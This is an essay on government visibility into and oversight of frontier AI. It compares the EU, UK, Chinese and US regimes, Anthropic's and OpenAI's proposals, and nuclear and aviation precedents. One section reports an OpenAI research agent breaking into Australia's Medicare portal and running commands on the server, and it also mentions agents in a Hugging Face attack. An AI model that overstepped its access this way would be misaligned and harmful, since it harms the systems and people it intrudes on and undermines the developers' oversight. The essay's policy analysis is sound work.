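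Under a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the law, signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agree to send the AI Office a safety report on each covered model by the time they release it in Europe. They also agree to report incidents within deadlines that range from two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show another way that it meets the law.

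The Act's main weakness is that its duties depend on a model being offered on the European market. They largely don't apply to an American company that builds a model purely to speed up its own research and never offers it in Europe.

The United Kingdom has a capable testing body but no frontier AI law. The government founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release. Officials can learn much more about a model's dangerous abilities from these tests than from a form sent to a regulator. But the institute can't demand access to a model, insist on more time or require a company to report an accident. A developer in a hurry could cut short the institute's access as easily as any other outside tester's.

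China's rules apply mainly to AI services offered to the public. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Companies that build an app on another company's approved model can usually go through a simpler registration. The assessments cover training data and the model's answers, with a strong emphasis on politically forbidden content.

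This gives Chinese officials a formal check before release, which American federal officials don't have. Chinese officials may learn little from it about the dangers most relevant to a race, because the measures exempt research and internal use that doesn't provide services to the public in China. The Chinese government probably has other ways to learn what its companies are doing, including informal pressure and party members on their staff, but outsiders can't tell how much it learns this way.

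### How Australia learned of a break-in

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. Nobody in the government knew until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister presented to parliament.

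OpenAI had assigned the agent to research medical spending. The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of a public one. It tried to get unpublished data from another health agency, failed, and turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where it found a way to run commands on the server. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

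| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
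| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

(Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts one more day before the email because it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.)

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and only because it was searching billions of old runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It then took at least 29 days to tell anyone in Australia, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during that time. There is no public evidence that OpenAI delayed its email to Australia because of the release, but Australian officials had no chance to raise the incident before the release.

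The government lost another nine days. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it also received hoaxes. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the break-in. Data-breach laws usually require the organisation that suffered the breach to report it, which doesn't help if only the intruding agent's owner knows about it.

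A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under California's 15-day deadline for critical incidents, counted from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 27 August, still 69 days after the break-in. New York's 72-hour deadline would have reduced this to 57 days. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay more than either deadline, because both start only when the company learns of an incident and so would not have made OpenAI notice sooner.

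On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and released six reports, none of which covered the Medicare case. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting outsiders go on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Delaying publication may be sensible, since announcing an unrepaired flaw invites other attackers, but that doesn't explain a month's delay in telling the victim privately.

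OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company would now immediately notify those affected and would support mandatory reporting. Mandatory reporting would also keep OpenAI from looking more dangerous than rivals that don't disclose their accidents.

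On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small site that tracks AI incidents. But the review created no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

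### What governments still miss

A developer in the United States can begin and finish a training run of any size without telling the federal government. California will normally learn about the model when the developer releases it. Anthropic's share prospectus gave the public more notice of the company's next big training run than any American AI law required. The EU may learn about a model before its release, but only if the model is meant for the EU market, and a notification doesn't show how training is going.

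Internal deployment is an even larger gap. Of the regimes compared here, only the state laws require regular reports on it, and these reports are summaries of the company's own assessment. They need not include how many copies of a model are running, what the copies can access or how much of the company's research they do. Unreleased models ran the agent that entered the Medicare portal and about 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident, so a government that looked only at released models would have missed them.

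Governments also know little about how companies use data centres. No federal rule has required reports on large clusters since January 2025. Export licences give some idea of where chips might go, but they can mislead. Lau and colleagues describe records, released by a House committee chairman in November, showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, so an analyst who treated approvals as deliveries would have greatly overestimated China's compute.

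US officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department added it to a trade blacklist only on 23 November, after months of investigation and a transfer of the case to the Justice Department. Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where their chips are. These checks would help to find smuggled chips, but not to learn what the chips are computing.

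Finally, governments need staff who can understand the reports. In California, the reports go to an agency that mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes, and in New York they go to a regulator of banks and insurers. Both agencies can hire specialists, but they will compete with companies that offer researchers millions of dollars. The UK institute already has specialists, but it has no right to demand reports.

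Australia also had an AI Safety Institute, but the officials who received OpenAI's email didn't think to involve it. They treated the break-in as an ordinary computer security problem, and a briefing for the minister called it "low impact". On 19 September, one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told the institute. The agency's head of cybersecurity replied that he was happy to "circle back with them next week".

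## What a government can do with what it sees

Information about a dangerous model reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it. Officials have to notice what a developer is doing, work out what it means, decide whether to step in, have the legal power to do so, and make the developer comply. In Australia the process stalled at the second step, because the staff who read OpenAI's email treated the break-in as an ordinary security problem.

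### From noticing a training run to stopping it

Suppose a company begins a 90-day training run on 100,000 chips, at a site like the 150 MW example. The run will reach about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model will turn out to be exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. One government has made no preparations and relies on satellite images. Another requires companies to declare large runs in advance, and has specialists and an emergency procedure ready. The times in this table are invented:

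| Step | What officials must do | How it can fail | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that the run has begun | The site looks like one that serves customers | 30 days | 0 days |
| Interpretation | Find out what the run is for and what safeguards the model has | The company gives vague answers that officials can't check | 30 days | 7 days |
| Decision | Agree whether the danger justifies stepping in | Each ministry waits for another | 21 days | 7 days |
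| Legal power | Obtain an order that the company must obey | The law covers releases but not training | 14 days | 3 days |
| Action | Make the company pause, and check that it has | The company moves the work to another site | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total | | | 96 days | 18 days |

The prepared government stops the run when it is a fifth complete, while the unprepared one acts six days after it has finished. The unprepared government could still keep the model from customers, but by then thieves may have copied it or employees may have started using it for research. Better satellites alone wouldn't solve this, because even if the unprepared government noticed the run immediately, it would still need 66 days to stop it. If it had no suitable law, it would have to pass one first, which could take years.

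Even 18 days is too slow for the largest sites, which could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. A government would have to do its checks before such a run began. There would be no new model to test yet, so officials would have to judge the company's plans, its security and the behaviour of its previous model.

### Four uses for the information

A government can use early warning of a model's abilities to prepare defences. If tests show that the model in the example can break into hospital systems, officials can ask software makers to fix the flaws before the model is released. Anthropic initially limited its Mythos model, which could find and exploit flaws in critical software, to selected partners, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models*. Preparing defences doesn't slow the development of more powerful models, but it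 also helps against foreign and open-weight models, which a government may have no power to stop.

A government can also require tests or a safety case before a company trains a larger model. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, a company might claim that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and support this with failed attempts by experts and tests of its filters. Reviewers can then look for gaps in the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, and that regulators could use them to check whether AI developers meet safety requirements. The requirement informs the government, but it slows a developer only if the developer has to wait for approval before carrying on.

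It isn't clear that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a very capable model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, considers experience with weaker models "helpful but insufficient" because many details will be different for more capable ones.

Governments can also use what they know to enforce a common rule, so that a careless company can't overtake a careful one. This could slow the race considerably, but it needs the most information. Officials would have to know about every covered developer's internal work, or a developer could cheat unnoticed.

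Finally, a government can confirm to rivals that a company has slowed down. For example, if an inspector had verified that Anthropic had postponed its next model, competitors would have had more reason to believe it than they had from a blog post. The confirmation would slow only rivals that are willing to hold back if others do.

### What Anthropic proposes

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory tests, as it can with unsafe aircraft, according to Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a law covering frontier developers. Diario TI and UA.News describe them in detail:

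- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at large banks.
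- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety measures had improved to match.

The November proposal covers training and internal use as well as release. This is a substantial change, since unreleased models were responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. But the proposal depends on decisions that Amodei leaves to others. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power but suggests no values for them. Capability is closer to what makes a model dangerous, but it is harder to measure. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped one of its own thresholds, partly because it couldn't tell with confidence whether a model had crossed it.

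The waiting period has a similar weakness. Tech Trenches points out that under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, the company decides which work counts as safety research. Some work is hard to classify. For instance, training a model to check its own code makes it both more reliable and more useful for building its successor. A legal waiting period would do little unless an outside evaluator made these judgements.

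Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, is narrower than the essay. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model's release or use only if it could foresee serious harm in the near future from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Serious harm means damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people killed or badly hurt. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind.

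These conditions would make it hard to stop the model in the example during training, when nobody could yet show what it would be able to do. The bill would also override some state laws, whereas Amodei's essay says states should be free to set stricter rules. UA.News reported that after the leak, one of Anthropic's lobbyists promised to revise the draft.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A ban would need at least as much visibility as his proposals, because officials would have to detect a forbidden project before it succeeded.

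### What OpenAI proposes

In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, OpenAI argues that governments need visibility into how AI's abilities are changing, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. Its main proposal is a mandatory evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before a model's release. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the center could not block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if the center missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on whether the center had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. In November, when three American developers released six models in ten days, a small team might have had to let some through untested.

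The institute also questions OpenAI's plan to create a new industry of private assessors. It thinks government assessors could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

In November, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds, the first of which would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely pieces.

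OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. This matters partly because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second will have a perplexity of 4, because 16¹⁰⁰ equals 4²⁰⁰. To compare companies, a regulator would have to make them all use the same text and method.

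UA.News points out that OpenAI's statement doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds or what would happen to a company that ignored them. In June, OpenAI's leaders had called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

### Risk limits, licences and chips

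The AI Futures Project proposes a regime based on safety cases, in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government sets a limit. The group judges that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan models the regime as a 12-month pause before the most dangerous stage of development. Gan's model reaches 40% only if a year of safety research removes about 64% of the danger at every later stage. If safety research were a quarter less productive, the chance of catastrophe after the pause would be 60%. The regime's value therefore depends heavily on what researchers achieve in the extra time.

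The regime also requires assessors to quantify the risk. Two competent assessors could disagree by a factor of ten about a danger that has never occurred, and a company would prefer the lower estimate.

Rules based on computing power avoid this problem, because officials can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. The campaign group ControlAI proposes that developers get a licence before any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and present detailed plans for reducing the risks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release and hand over code, training data and parameters on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department could propose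 a different definition of a covered model, but Congress would have to approve it. That would make it hard to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who would judge the model | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | New frontier models | Government or licensed testers | Training, internal use and release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Very large developers | Registered evaluators, then a judge | Release or use, if the risk is severe and near |
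| OpenAI's June plan | Frontier models before release | A federal testing center | Nothing, on the basis of a test result |
| OpenAI's November statement | Each new level of capability | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Futures Project's regime | Frontier companies | Outside assessors | Development above a set level of risk |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | Department of Energy | Release without taking part in testing |
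| ControlAI's training licence | Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | A national regulator | Training without a licence |

Other proposals focus on AI chips. Mowshowitz lists three export-control bills that Amodei supports, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

### Could governments misuse what they learn?

Officials who discover that a domestic company is close to a breakthrough may want to speed up its work. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president might be able to take control of AGI development through the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to accept government contracts.

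Keeping the government uninformed wouldn't remove this temptation, since the commission made its recommendation when the government knew little about what developers were doing internally. Less information can also make a rival look more threatening than it is, as happened with the missile gap. But it would be safer to put inspectors in an agency that has no duty to promote AI. Congress made a similar separation in nuclear power in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave regulation to a new body. A president could still demand the inspectors' findings, so Congress would also have to restrict how officials may use them.

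A government could also use the power to block models to punish companies that displease it. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The public rules give the administration no such power, but a company that depends on federal contracts and export licences may not want to refuse an informal request.

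Clear limits on the power would help. Amodei's June proposal confined it to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could worsen those dangers. It also called for protection against political favouritism, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval is another protection, but it takes time that officials may not have. A law could let a regulator suspend a model immediately and have the order lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it.

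OpenAI argues that competition itself helps prevent a concentration of power. If so, strict licensing could concentrate power by leaving only a few developers, all dependent on the same officials. Thresholds that exempt smaller companies reduce this risk. Anthropic's bill would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their yearly research spending on AI exceeded $1 billion. The government could also pay for the tests so that newcomers don't have to.

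### Leaks, false comfort and escape

Inspectors who learn how a company trains its models could pass its methods to a rival or a foreign state. Under Amodei's September proposal, evaluators could enter a company's offices, use its systems and read its internal risk assessments. They could publish their findings, with some restrictions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. To protect trade secrets, companies have given evaluators less access than this.

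Inspectors need much more access to judge a safety case than to confirm that a company has paused. They need only the company's job schedules and some power readings to confirm a pause, and they could examine these on its premises. Companies have security weaknesses even without inspectors. Anthropic said in November that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

A more serious danger is that officials will trust reports they shouldn't. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one of its own. A developer that pays for its own evaluation can also influence the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that Anthropic's bill might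 let developers pay the evaluators who judge them. Public funding would weaken that conflict of interest, as would a levy on all developers if the government chose who inspects whom. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must approve any private assessors and keep the power to act when they fail.

Good oversight can also encourage developers to hurry. In Gan's model, if audits make safety research more productive, developers respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26–34% of the benefit. The audits are still worthwhile, but a government that ignored this response would overestimate how much they help.

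Foreign developers may escape the rules altogether. President Trump has argued for lighter regulation on the grounds that China could catch up. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants to prevent that by other means. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect models against theft and distillation.

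Mandatory waits could work for a while. According to Amodei, American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, WPXI reports. If two successive models each had to wait 90 days, and each day of waiting delayed progress by a day, the United States would lose about six months of its lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could continue research with their older models. But a much longer delay would require China's agreement, and Amodei acknowledges that such an agreement would have to address secret cheating.

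None of the proposed powers would let a government recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For those models, visibility is mainly useful for warning defenders.

### Nuclear inspections and the Boeing 737 MAX

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspection schedule on how quickly a country could turn its nuclear material into a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. AI inspectors could likewise check developers more often when they could finish a training run or develop a dangerous new use sooner.

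Inspections in North Korea show how useful this evidence can be. In 1992 IAEA samples contradicted the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut its reactor at Yongbyon, and inspectors confirmed for eight years that it stayed shut. But the inspectors could see only the sites they visited, and they could not make North Korea keep its promise. In 2002 the United States accused the country of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested a bomb in 2006.

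After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered that Iraq had been secretly working on a nuclear bomb, partly at a site they had regularly visited. Governments responded by giving the agency broader rights to look for undeclared activities. AI would be harder to inspect because a state can copy a finished model in minutes, which it can't do with plutonium.

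Regulators can also fail when they have both the information and the power to act. Amodei wants AI regulation to work like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor readings led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. About five weeks later, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have around 15 more fatal crashes over its life.

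The FAA had already told airlines to give pilots instructions for handling the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after China, the European Union and many others had done so.

The FAA had relied heavily on Boeing employees to assess the aircraft on its behalf, which is a reason not to let AI developers choose or supervise their own evaluators. But more independent inspectors would not have been enough after the first crash, because by then the agency's own experts had already estimated the danger. A law on AI could address this by stating in advance which test results automatically suspend a model. The model would then stay off until officials justified letting it run.
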